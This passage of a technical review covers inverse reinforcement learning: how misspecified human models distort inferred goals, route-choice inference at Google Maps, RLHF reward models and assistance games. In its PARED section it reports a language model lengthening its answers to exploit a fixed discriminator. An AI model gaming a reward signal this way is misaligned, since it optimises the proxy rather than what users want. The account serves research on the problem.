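Assuming Boltzmann rationality works much better. Take a driver who picks the best of three roads on 98 per cent of mornings and each of the others on 1 per cent, however bad they are. She isn't Boltzmann-rational, since she makes serious mistakes as often as minor ones, but an observer who assumes she is will still identify the best road. The observer will also conclude that the other two roads are equally bad, because she takes them equally often, although one may be far worse. The observer is guaranteed to identify the best action only if people choose it most often in every situation. This condition fails for a smoker who wants to quit but smokes every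 day, and for a commuter who usually takes the wrong road because she has a false belief about journey times.

A wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, so it is harmless by both standards. But if the observer has fixed the value of a dollar in advance, a wrong β can distort the inferred dollar value of an hour.

If the observer assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities, no model in the table can guarantee that even the inferred best policies are right. Skalse and Abate found the discount factor result surprising, because researchers usually choose that value somewhat arbitrarily. They also noted that their standards required exact agreement. They wrote in 2023 that if the assumed values were nearly right, the inferred ranking of policies would presumably be similar to the true one.

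### Small errors that reverse the goal

A year later, Skalse and Abate (2024) tested that presumption in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replacing the yes-or-no standards with a distance between reward functions called STARC. To compute it, they first remove the parts of each reward function that never affect the ranking of policies, namely potential shaping and redistribution. They then rescale what remains to length 1 and take half the straight-line distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in exactly the opposite order. Any reward function that ranks some policy above another is 0.5 away from one that ranks all policies equally. A small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap in reward between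 the best and worst policies.

A model is now $\epsilon$-robust if the inferred reward function always lies within $\epsilon$ of the true one, with the same side conditions as before. For the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models, Skalse and Abate show that this allows an error, whatever its cause, exactly when the person behaves as the model predicts she would if she had a slightly different goal, one within $\epsilon$ of her own.

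That condition is hard to check, so Skalse and Abate also considered a simpler one, that the person's policy is always within some small distance $\delta$ of the policy the model predicts for her goal. They prove that, for any $\delta$ above zero and any $\epsilon$ below 1, no continuous behavioural model can guarantee that the inferred goal will then be within $\epsilon$ of the true one. This result covers the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models, which are both continuous.

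A choice between two roads illustrates the idea of the proof. If the toll road is better for the commuter by 0.01 and $\beta = 1$, she takes it on 50.25 per cent of mornings. If it is worse by 0.01, she takes it on 49.75 per cent. These goals are exact opposites, yet the policies differ by half a percentage point. A tiny flaw in the model can therefore lead us to infer the opposite goal. So can an unlucky sample, since an estimate based on ten thousand mornings still has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

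The problem remains even if we exclude people who care as little about their route as she does. Skalse and Abate agree that such small reward functions are unlikely, but potential shaping can make any reward function larger without changing behaviour, as the cancelling rewards for reaching and leaving the café did. Two reward functions that are almost identical but express opposite goals can both contain the same large added rewards, so both pass a test of minimum size. The theorem does not cover a stricter test that removes the added rewards first and then checks whether anything substantial is left.

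Their other results show that an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can put the inferred reward function at least 0.5 away from the person's own. If the commuter discounts by 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89, the observer may infer a reward of 890 for reaching the café and −1,000 for leaving it on the next step. These cancel at the assumed rate, but at her true rate the visit appears to have a net reward of −10, even if the café means nothing to her. The same problem arises with transition probabilities when a driver plans with a false belief about how often the road is jammed and the observer uses the true odds. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary a good deal, so it would be optimistic to assume an error of only 0.01.

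In the café example, the harm depends on how a system uses the inferred goal. If it plans for the same roads with the same wrong rate, the errors in the rate and the goal cancel, and its recommendations are correct. The recommendations become wrong when someone corrects the rate or reuses the goal in a different city.

### Errors that stay in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion. They assume the reward function has a list of unknown parameters, $\theta$, such as the weights on time and money. The observer picks the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable under the assumed model $\tilde\pi$, but the person follows $\pi^*$. They compare $\tilde\pi$ with $\pi^*$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts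 samples from another.

Their first result is that, for any recorded data with continuous actions, such as steering angles, one could construct a driver who is as close as we like to the assumed model but whose true goal is far from the inferred one. The recorded angles are her most likely actions, so the error isn't due to an unlucky sample. The construction puts a tall, extremely narrow spike of probability density at each recorded angle. Such narrow spikes contain almost no probability in total, so they barely change the divergence from the assumed model. But the inference depends on the density at exactly those angles, where the difference is large. The squared error in the inferred goal's parameters can exceed half of the largest squared distance between any two possible goals.

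Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The invented driver's bias has to fall on exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. She would also turn the wheel to one exact angle and hardly ever to a slightly different one, which no real driver does.

They rule out such cases by requiring both policies to be *strongly log-concave* in the parameters. Roughly, an action that has become less likely as a reward parameter rises cannot become more likely again as it rises further. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

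$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred parameters. The right side is the average divergence between the person and the model in the situations the person meets, multiplied by a constant. Any improvement in the model that reduces this divergence lowers the bound on the error in proportion. The constant $c$ measures how sharply an action's log-probability curves as the parameters change. If behaviour depends only weakly on the goal, $c$ is small and the bound is loose.

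Hong and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft with continuous controls. When they simulated various biases, small divergences did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward where log-concavity was likely to hold. They then derived a bias from real people's demonstrations and found the same. The experiments support the view that the worst cases are rare, although Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails. These results are compatible with Chan and colleagues' earlier finding that assuming Boltzmann noise could be worse than ignoring the behaviour altogether, because Chan and colleagues studied strong biases, and the bound permits large errors when the divergence is large.

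### One commuter, two verdicts

The two sets of theorems are compatible, and an example with a small false belief shows why. The commuter values her time at 14.50 dollars an hour, so the free road is better for her by 17 cents a trip. She thinks the toll road saves 21 minutes, but it saves 20. An observer who assumes she knows the true figure will infer that she values her time at 15.23 dollars an hour.

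Her belief is wrong by 5 per cent and so is the inferred price, which is the kind of proportionate error that Hong and colleagues hope for. But the toll road is worth taking only for someone who values an hour at more than 15 dollars, and the true and inferred prices fall on opposite sides of that threshold. The inferred goal therefore ranks the two roads in the wrong order, and in this one-decision problem its STARC distance from the true goal is 1, the maximum. A navigation system using the inferred goal would send her down the wrong road every morning, costing her 17 cents each time, which is a small loss but the entire difference in value between the two roads.

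Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' measure because two reward functions can have similar parameters but reward opposite behaviour. Hong and colleagues chose it because they could not guarantee anything about performance. In some environments, small differences between goals have large effects on performance, and the observer may not know where the system will use the inferred reward function.

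The papers also start from different assumptions about what behaviour can reveal. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of parameters fits the data, and treat partial identifiability as a separate issue. Strong log-concavity requires this assumption, because some changes to the reward, such as potential shaping, leave the probabilities unchanged, so there is no curvature in those directions. Skalse and Abate rely on such changes in their counterexamples about discounting and traffic. They also criticise log-concavity as opaque and mostly unexamined by Hong and colleagues.

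Finally, a single bad pair of goals is enough to break Skalse and Abate's guarantee, while Hong and colleagues' bound is an average over possible data sets. Skalse and Abate accept that their negative results might not hold if the observer could restrict the possible goals. For example, if only one event in the environment carries reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. But the observer would need to know in advance that the true goal lies within the restricted set.

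On this evidence, a small error in the model will usually do modest harm, but nobody can guarantee this without further assumptions about the person's goals. Many human errors also aren't small. When the commuter wrongly thought the toll road saved 40 minutes, the observer concluded that she valued her time at twice the true figure.

### Options the person never considered

Some errors skew the inferred goal in a predictable direction, and a designer may be able to choose the safer error. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies mistakes about the *choice set*, the options a person picks from. In its example, a shop sells two packets of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes she compared both packets infers that she likes flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

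The commuter example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is also a free 30-minute back road that she has never heard of. If she always takes the toll road, she is paying five dollars to save 20 minutes over the 45-minute road, which shows that she values her time at 15 dollars an hour or more. An observer who believes that she also rejected the back road concludes that she is paying five dollars to save five minutes, and so values her time at 60 dollars an hour or more.

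Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot that was wrong about which options a person had. They used four grids of 20 by 20 squares, where the person crosses lava to reach a goal. They generated random pairs of choice sets, one for the person and one that the robot believed she had, with 24 cases for each kind of mismatch. The robot tended to be overconfident when it overlooked some of the person's options, and underconfident when it assumed she had options she didn't have. The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, so the robot's best plan often stayed the same.

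The exception was a mismatch in which the person's and the robot's sets of options each contained some that the other lacked, and only the robot's set contained the best option overall. Regret in this case could be ten times worse than the worst results for the most similar mismatches. In the extreme case, the person's choice ranks last in the robot's set when judged by her true goal, and the robot concludes that she wants the opposite.

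They also prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set, and each set is equally likely to be the true one or the one the robot assumes. Swapping the sets then turns every loss into an equal gain. A gain is possible because they compare the robot with one that knows the right choice set, and a mistaken belief can happen to push the robot towards the true goal. In practice the errors probably won't be symmetrical. A programmer with a complete map will more often include roads that a driver doesn't know than leave out roads that she does know.

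In a fifth grid, the simulated person had a more natural bias. People tend to treat a "goal" as the place where a trip ends, so she considered only routes that ended at the goal, which forced her to take a long route through lava. The robot's list included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and the robot assumed that she had considered and rejected it. The resulting regret was 0.666, where reaching the goal was worth 2.

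A robot can most easily detect that its model is wrong when a person does something that isn't on its list of options. It can then fall back on a safe policy. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers might deliberately err towards the less harmful kinds of mismatch, but they leave this for future work.

### Bringing people closer to the model

If a model of human error will never fit people perfectly, perhaps people can be influenced to behave more like the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, with people who compared two recorded paths instead of giving demonstrations. The paths showed a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and earned 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers first taught everyone these rewards, so they knew what a sensible comparison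 would be.

Developers have to assume how people choose between two recorded paths. Under the usual model, *partial return*, people prefer the path that collected more reward during the recording. Under the *regret* model, they prefer the path whose moves were closer to the best possible ones. For example, one vehicle might pick up coins while wandering away from its destination, and another might head straight for the destination but not arrive before the recording stops. The partial return model predicts that people will prefer the first vehicle's path, and the regret model predicts that they will prefer the second's.

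The researchers compared three ways of influencing people:

- *Showing the numbers.* In groups of 39 to 43 people, some saw each path's partial return, some saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Both kinds of information brought people's choices significantly closer to the corresponding model, and developers could generally learn better reward functions from them. This only shows that influence is possible, because nobody can display such numbers when the reward function is unknown.
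- *Training.* Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two measures and then judged the same 50 pairs of paths. Both groups again moved significantly towards their model. When the researchers moved the judging to a new game with different rewards, training in partial return still had an effect, but training in regret did not. They suspect fatigue, and the untrained group's choices were already fairly close to the regret model.
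- *Changing the question.* Rewording what people were asked increased conformity, but the effect was statistically significant only for certain models in certain settings.

People who conform to a model don't necessarily reveal their goals better. In the training experiment, people taught the regret model gave comparisons that led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's did. People taught the partial return model also matched it more closely than before, but the reward functions learned from their comparisons performed comparatively poorly.

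Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They could check the results against the true reward function because they had written it. A developer has no such check for a commuter's goals. If the developer trains her to compare routes by adding up minutes and dollars, her answers may fit the model perfectly because she has stopped mentioning the junction where she once had an accident.

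## Results on real behaviour: route choice and language models

Researchers studying records of real driving have no true reward function to check their results against, so they measure how well the inferred one predicts trips that the algorithm has not seen.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed maximum entropy IRL to model how drivers choose routes. They recorded the GPS positions of 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering over 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, then fitted the model to a fifth of the rest and tested it on the remaining 7,403.

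The model described each route by 22 features, such as the number of left turns and the miles driven on each type of road. It learned one weight for each feature and assumed that all 25 drivers shared these weights, whatever their destination. Ziebart and colleagues expressed the weights in seconds of driving. For example, the model added 1.4 seconds for every separate stretch of road, which penalized routes made up of many short streets.

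For each test trip, the researchers gave the maximum entropy model the start and destination and compared its most probable route with the driver's. On average, the two routes shared 78.8 per cent of the distance. A model that always picked the fastest route matched 72.4 per cent, and the Boltzmann rule, applied at each junction, matched 77.7 per cent at best.

The model assigns a probability to every route, so an observer can also use it to infer a driver's destination from the part of the trip already driven. Ziebart and colleagues did this in a companion study, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008).

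### Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to the world's road network. Their data came from people who used Google Maps' navigation mode during a two-week period.

| | Pittsburgh taxis | Google Maps (driving) |
|---|---|---|
| Road segments | over 300,000 | about 200 million |
| Trips used for fitting | about 1,850 | 110 million |
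| Numbers the algorithm adjusts | about 20 | about 360 million |
| What counts as a match | at least 90 per cent of the distance | exactly the same route |
| Trips matched by the fastest route | 43.1 per cent | 38.9 per cent |
| Trips matched by the best IRL model | 53.0 per cent | 49.6 per cent |

Google already did better than picking the fastest route by adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. This method matched 42.8 per cent of trips, and IRL improved on it by about 7 percentage points, or 15.9 per cent in relative terms. The relative gain for scooters and other two-wheelers was 24.1 per cent. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) presents both gains as global, but the two-wheeler figure comes from only nine metropolitan areas.

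The project shows one advantage of inferring a reward function over copying a policy. A policy for 200 million road segments would have to specify what to do on each segment for each of 200 million destinations, which is 40 quadrillion combinations. A reward function needs only a score for each move, and the same scores work for every destination. Google can calculate and store the scores in advance, then run a fast search for the best route when someone asks for directions.

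Fitting the rewards was the hard part, because maximum entropy's backward pass has to cover the whole network again each time the rewards change. Barnes and colleagues therefore developed a compromise called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP):

1. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the best route to the destination from every point, given the current rewards.
2. Starting from the values of those routes, the algorithm runs the maximum entropy calculation for only $H$ steps.
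3. It predicts a driver who chooses with some randomness for the next $H$ steps and then follows the best route exactly.
4. It compares the roads this imaginary driver uses with the roads the real driver used, and adjusts the rewards to bring the two closer.

Several older methods correspond to particular values of the horizon $H$. With $H = 0$ the driver never errs. With $H = 1$ she follows the Boltzmann rule, and with no limit on $H$ she follows maximum entropy. A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70 per cent faster than with maximum entropy.

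Barnes and colleagues suggest that $H = 10$ works best because people weigh many alternatives nearby and simplify what lies further ahead. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. In the nine test areas, RHIP matched 50.3 per cent of car trips and maximum entropy 50.1 per cent. They call the gain over the next-best method significant, but they used a threshold of $p < 0.122$, which is looser than the usual 0.05. RHIP also assumes that the driver makes no errors after the tenth step, which is odd if the driver cannot plan that far ahead.

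### Where the accuracy came from

The choice of error model mattered much less than the form of the reward function. The table gives the percentage of car trips matched in the nine areas.

| Form of the reward function | No errors | Boltzmann | Maximum entropy | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of road features | 42.4 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
| Neural network | 42.4 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
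| A separate number for every road segment | 48.5 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
| Neural network plus a number for every segment | 46.8 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.3 |

Allowing for some error usually helped by a few points, but the kind of error assumed made little difference. Giving every road segment its own number added about four points under RHIP. These numbers account for nearly all of the 360 million in the final model, and they are hard to interpret as goals. If drivers use a street more than its features predict, its number goes up, whether because they like the view, follow a habit or know something the map leaves out.

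Google's map treated a road in Nottingham as private property because it had a gate, so the old method sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and local drivers went straight through. The IRL model learned to send people the same way by giving the gated segment a large positive reward. The reward compensated for the map's error about the drivers' options and didn't reflect any special liking for that segment. If an engineer later corrected the map but kept the old rewards, the model would overvalue the road.

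Barnes and colleagues also trained a separate reward function for each region of the world, and found that each one predicted routes less well outside its own region. They interpret this as evidence of local preferences, though local errors in the map could also have contributed.

### What a matching route shows

A high match rate does not show that an algorithm has recovered anyone's goals. A navigation system that always recommends the toll road matches eight of the commuter's ten trips, whatever her reasons for taking them. If those eight trips were mistakes and the system corrected them, it would match only two. A system can therefore score lower because it recommends better routes than the ones she took.

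The same goes for the half of all trips that Google's model failed to match. Some of those drivers probably missed a turning, some wanted to pass a shop, and some knew about a closed road. Barnes and colleagues accept that their model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want, despite their efforts to remove poor routes from the data. Everyone in the data was also using navigation. Many drivers were presumably following a route the app had suggested, so the record partly reflects Google's earlier recommendations.

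A better test would check whether the inferred goals still predicted drivers' choices when their circumstances changed. Google's test trips came from the same fortnight as its training trips, so tolls and typical traffic can't have changed much. Live experiments, which give the new routes to only some users, come closer to such a test because drivers can reject a suggestion. Barnes reports "intuitive wins" from these experiments but gives no figures.

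Even so, matching may be good enough for choosing a route. Skalse and Abate showed that the Boltzmann model identifies the best action as long as people choose that action most often. This is a reasonable assumption about experienced drivers on familiar roads, and an error usually delays them by only a few minutes.

### Choosing between two answers

In RLHF, developers of language models infer rewards from another kind of behaviour, a labeller's choice between two answers to the same prompt. They use many such choices to train a *reward model*, usually a neural network that gives each answer a score. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the usual rule from random utility, as transport economists do. The probability that a labeller prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for prompt $x$ is

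$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-[r(x,y) - r(x,y')]\big)}.$$

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and $\beta = 1$, so the best-fitting reward function is again not unique. Zeng and colleagues note that it becomes unique only if the score of some reference answer is known.

They also give the matching rule for demonstrations, in which a person writes an answer instead of choosing one:

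$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\alpha\big).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the probability that the person writes $y$ by default, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the default holds. To apply this rule exactly, an observer needs a list of every answer the person could have written. A comparison doesn't require such a list because the labeller is shown both options.

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that judging an answer is easier than producing a good one. People also often don't behave the way they would like a machine to behave. Someone who drives fast may still want a cautious automated taxi, and we would learn this only by asking them about the taxi.

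With $\beta$ fixed at 1, however, the rule treats careful and careless labellers alike, and developers can't estimate $\beta$ from the comparisons without a calibration task with known rewards. Some researchers have allowed for carelessness by assuming that labellers follow the rule 90 per cent of the time and otherwise choose at random. Neither version accounts for systematic errors. If labellers skim the answers and pick whichever looks more thorough, the reward model will learn that people want answers that look thorough.

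Labellers also disagree with one another. In an early project that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, researchers and paid labellers picked the best of four texts, so guessing would produce 25 per cent agreement. The researchers agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time, but they agreed with the labellers only 38 or 46 per cent of the time, depending on the task. In a later project with a different task, labellers agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, after screening that favoured people who agreed with the researchers. Such screening makes the data more consistent but also changes whose preferences the system learns.

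Developers usually fit a single reward function to all the labellers. As with the thousand drivers, a 73 per cent majority for a short answer can mean either that every labeller slightly prefers it or that two groups of labellers strongly disagree. If there are two groups, the reward function does not describe any labeller's preferences.

### Learning a reward from written answers

Developers also have many expert-written answers that serve as demonstrations. They normally use these for *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), a form of behavioural cloning that trains a language model to reproduce the answers. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) asked whether their method, PARED, could also recover a readable reward function from the same answers.

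PARED reduces each answer to eight numbers. Two are ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, which another language model supplies. Five measure how much of the answer belongs to each of five topics that a statistical method finds in the texts, and the last is the answer's length. The method then works in a loop:

1. It trains a simple classifier, called a *discriminator*, to tell the demonstrations apart from the language model's own answers. The discriminator sees only the eight numbers, their squares and their products in pairs.
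2. The language model writes new answers, and the discriminator is trained again on a mixture of old and recent ones.
3. Each new answer earns a reward of $\log D$, where $D$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to its being a demonstration.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and 4,000 demonstrations, half for adult users and half for children. Each audience had its own discriminator. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the trained model's answers with those of the original Qwen model on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged each pair once in each order, and a pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts conflicted.

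| Training after the original model | Win rate against the original, without ties |
|---|---|
| PARED only | 72.1 per cent |
| SFT only | 79.0 per cent |
| SFT, then reward for helpfulness and harmlessness ratings | 73.8 per cent |
| SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 82.0 per cent |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8 per cent |

DPO trains the model to favour the demonstrations over its own earlier answers, without a separate reward function. PARED worked best when added to SFT, raising the win rate from 79.0 to 85.8 per cent. Simply maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings made the fine-tuned model worse, which suggests the discriminator had learned something useful about how the demonstrations balanced the features. PARED's margin over DPO is less certain, because the 95 per cent intervals for the two win rates overlap slightly.

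The results were less consistent elsewhere. With Gemma 3-4B, another small model, PARED raised the win rate after SFT from 50.1 to 61.8 per cent, but the gain came from the answers for children. Maximising the ratings directly did better there, at 75.9 per cent. On a different set of prompts, Qwen did better with PARED alone than with SFT followed by PARED.

### How length became a shortcut

The readable features helped explain why answers became too long in one version of the experiment, in which Wiliński and colleagues trained the discriminator once and then left it unchanged. Its weights on length were positive for both audiences, so the model could earn more reward by writing more. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), although the demonstrations averaged 532.

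By the end, the discriminator ranked a real expert demonstration above one of the model's answers in only about 8 per cent of pairs, even though the win rate had fallen to 58.1 per cent. Retraining the discriminator as the model changed kept the average answer length near 648 tokens and produced the 85.8 per cent result.

Removing length from the list of features worked nearly as well. The fine-tuned model then reached 83.7 per cent with a fixed discriminator and 84.6 per cent with a retrained one. For the model without SFT, removing length raised the win rate with retraining from 72.1 to 84.6 per cent. In that case, the researchers' decision to include length mattered more than the weight the algorithm learned for it.

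Wiliński and colleagues met the same problem with VARL, a 2026 method that rewards answers for passing an automatic check and for resembling human demonstrations. When the discriminator received whole stories, it used their length as a shortcut and training became unstable. Training was steadier when the discriminator received summarised features instead.

### Whose goals did PARED learn?

Despite the paper's title, no human wrote the demonstrations in these experiments. GPT-5.1 wrote those for the main experiment, under instructions to be helpful and reasonably safe for adults and stricter for children. Language models also rated the features and judged the results. The experiments show that a short list of features can convey useful information from one language model to another, but they provide very little evidence about human goals. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstrations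 were not human data and that the judge may have favoured a certain style or length.

Human demonstrations would not remove another difficulty, which is that the reward depends on the learner as well as the demonstrator. With enough data and a flexible enough discriminator,

$$D = \frac{q_E}{q_E + q_\pi},$$

where $q_E$ is how often the demonstrator produces a given set of features and $q_\pi$ is how often the learner does. Suppose a learner copies the commuter, who takes the toll road eight times in ten. If the learner always takes the free road, $D$ is 1 for the toll road and 0.17 for the free road, so the reward favours the toll road. If the learner always takes the toll road, $D$ is 0.44 for the toll road and 1 for the free road, and the reward favours the free road. Once the learner takes the toll road eight times in ten as well, $D$ is one half for both and the reward has no preference.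 The commuter's goals were the same throughout.

The reward is a training signal for making the learner more like the demonstrator, as Christiano had said of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

### Recovering a language model's training goal

Trained language models allow a test of IRL that isn't possible with commuters, because a model's developers know what they rewarded. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues trained two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using a known reward function that gave higher scores to less toxic text. They then tried to recover that function from the models' outputs.

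The algorithm searched for a score that ranked non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the model before training. The score was a weighted sum of the original language model's internal activations, and the algorithm fitted only the weights, leaving the model unchanged. On 500 new sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered reward functions classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger.

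Joselowitz and colleagues also retrained the original models with the recovered rewards. In the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4 per cent before any training to 6.7 per cent with the true reward and 6.2 per cent with the recovered one, a difference within the variation between runs. In the larger model, it fell only from 23.7 per cent to about 22 per cent with either reward, so there was little improvement to reproduce. When the first round of training had gone badly, the recovered rewards were poor too. Those for the smaller model classified sentences no better than chance, and retraining with them made its output more toxic.

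Even the successful recoveries did not produce a single reward function. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a version of the reward at each of 60 stages of fitting. Eight versions classified the sentences about equally well, but some mostly penalized toxic text while others mostly rewarded harmless text. They regard this variety as a strength because they think it reflects the range of human preferences. That interpretation is hard to accept, since all eight versions came from the same data and language model. The differences reflect what the data left undetermined, so someone still has to decide which version to use.

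The test was also easier than a real audit would be, because the researchers knew that the hidden goal concerned toxicity and the algorithm learned from text already sorted into toxic and non-toxic examples. For a model whose training is secret, they advise choosing prompts that capture the property of interest, such as factual accuracy. This can show whether the model favours accurate answers, but it may miss a goal that nobody thought to look for.

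## Letting the inferred goals guide an AI's decisions

A record of behaviour usually fits several goals, and a system that is supposed to help has to act before anyone knows which of them is right. Suppose roadworks jam the toll road on 90 per cent of mornings. In the earlier example, the free road is then better for the commuter by 0.6 if she hates jams, and the toll road is better by 1 if she doesn't care about them. Her navigation system gives the first explanation a probability of 0.55 and the second 0.45. It could choose a road in three ways:

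- *Maximise the single best estimate.* The system treats the likeliest goal as certain and sends her down the free road.
- *Maximise expected reward.* The system averages over both goals. Compared with the free road, the toll road is worth $0.45 \times 1 - 0.55 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, so the system sends her down the toll road.
- *Ask first.* If she answers correctly, she gets the toll road when it is better for her and the free road otherwise. This is worth $0.45 \times 1 = 0.45$, which is 0.33 more than choosing the toll road without asking. The system should therefore ask unless the interruption costs her more than 0.33.

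A robot that acts only on its single best estimate of a person's goals ignores how much she loses if that estimate is wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) extends a result of Ramachandran and Amir's to show that averaging over her possible goals, weighted by probability, is the best rule for a robot that can learn nothing more about them. A robot that can still learn may do better by asking her, or by acting in a way that prompts an informative response.

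Averaging requires a common unit for the different goals. If the system doubled every reward under the first explanation, the free road's average would be higher by 0.21. If the system doesn't know her β, her behaviour doesn't determine the unit, so the average depends on the unit the programmer chose.

### Serving a goal without acquiring it

A robot should aim to help a person get what she wants, and use the reward function it infers with IRL as information about how to do that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out the problem with having the robot maximise the inferred reward function as its own. After observing a person's morning routine, such a robot might try to get coffee for itself instead of for her. Likewise, a car that took over the commuter's reward function would try to get itself to her office by nine, even if she wasn't in the car.

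Another, less obvious flaw in the plan is that IRL assumes the person acts as she would if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where she keeps the spare beans or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. She would teach it better by explaining the steps and letting it try, even if the first cups are undrinkable.

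Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deal with both flaws by making the robot and the person players in the same game. They call it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and later researchers usually call it an *assistance game*. It starts from a Markov decision process and makes these changes:

- There are two players, a person and a robot, each with their own set of actions. What happens next depends on both.
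- The reward is $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the person's action and the robot's. The parameter $\theta$ contains whatever the robot doesn't know about the person's goals, such as the price she puts on an hour.
- Both players know how likely each value of $\theta$ was at the outset, but only the person knows the actual value.

In every round, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which is the person's. Nobody has to program the robot to learn or tell the person to teach, because both get more reward when the robot knows $\theta$. An earlier model of assistance, published by Alan Fern and colleagues in 2014, also had a robot help someone whose goal it didn't know, but it treated the person as part of the environment, so she had no reason to teach.

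Games between two players with private information are normally extremely hard to solve, but an assistance game is easier because $\theta$ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see $\theta$, and that the robot can play optimally by considering only the current state and its current belief about $\theta$. The solution describes the best the two players could do if they agreed on their strategies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept is infeasible in practice because nobody can program the person.

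### Why the person should teach

In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot initially treats every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

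Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes she is simply doing what is best for her infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

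She should make one of each if $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Counting the robot's output, making one of each earns her 51 and making staples earns her $92(1-\theta)$, which is less than 51 if $\theta$ is above 41/92. By symmetry, making paperclips earns her less than 51 if $\theta$ is below 51/92. Someone acting for herself alone would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

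Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a simulated grid, with 500 random reward functions and a robot that used maximum entropy IRL. An expert demonstrator went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator that took the robot's inference into account visited other rewarding areas too, and the robot then had significantly lower regret. The robot learned best when it expected a moderate amount of noise. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many goals that predict the same path. The test shows that teaching would help, but because the demonstrators were algorithms, it doesn't show whether people teach this way.

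Teaching complicates IRL, because a person who knows that a system is learning from her may depart from its model of her behaviour to teach it. The commuter might take the free road one morning to show her navigation system that she finds it acceptable, but a system that assumes she acts only for herself will treat the trip as a preference or a mistake. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied people who are still discovering what they like while a robot assists them. The robot could learn as well as is theoretically possible if they used their actions purely as signals, but it could perform arbitrarily badly if it decoded those signals differently from how they meant them.

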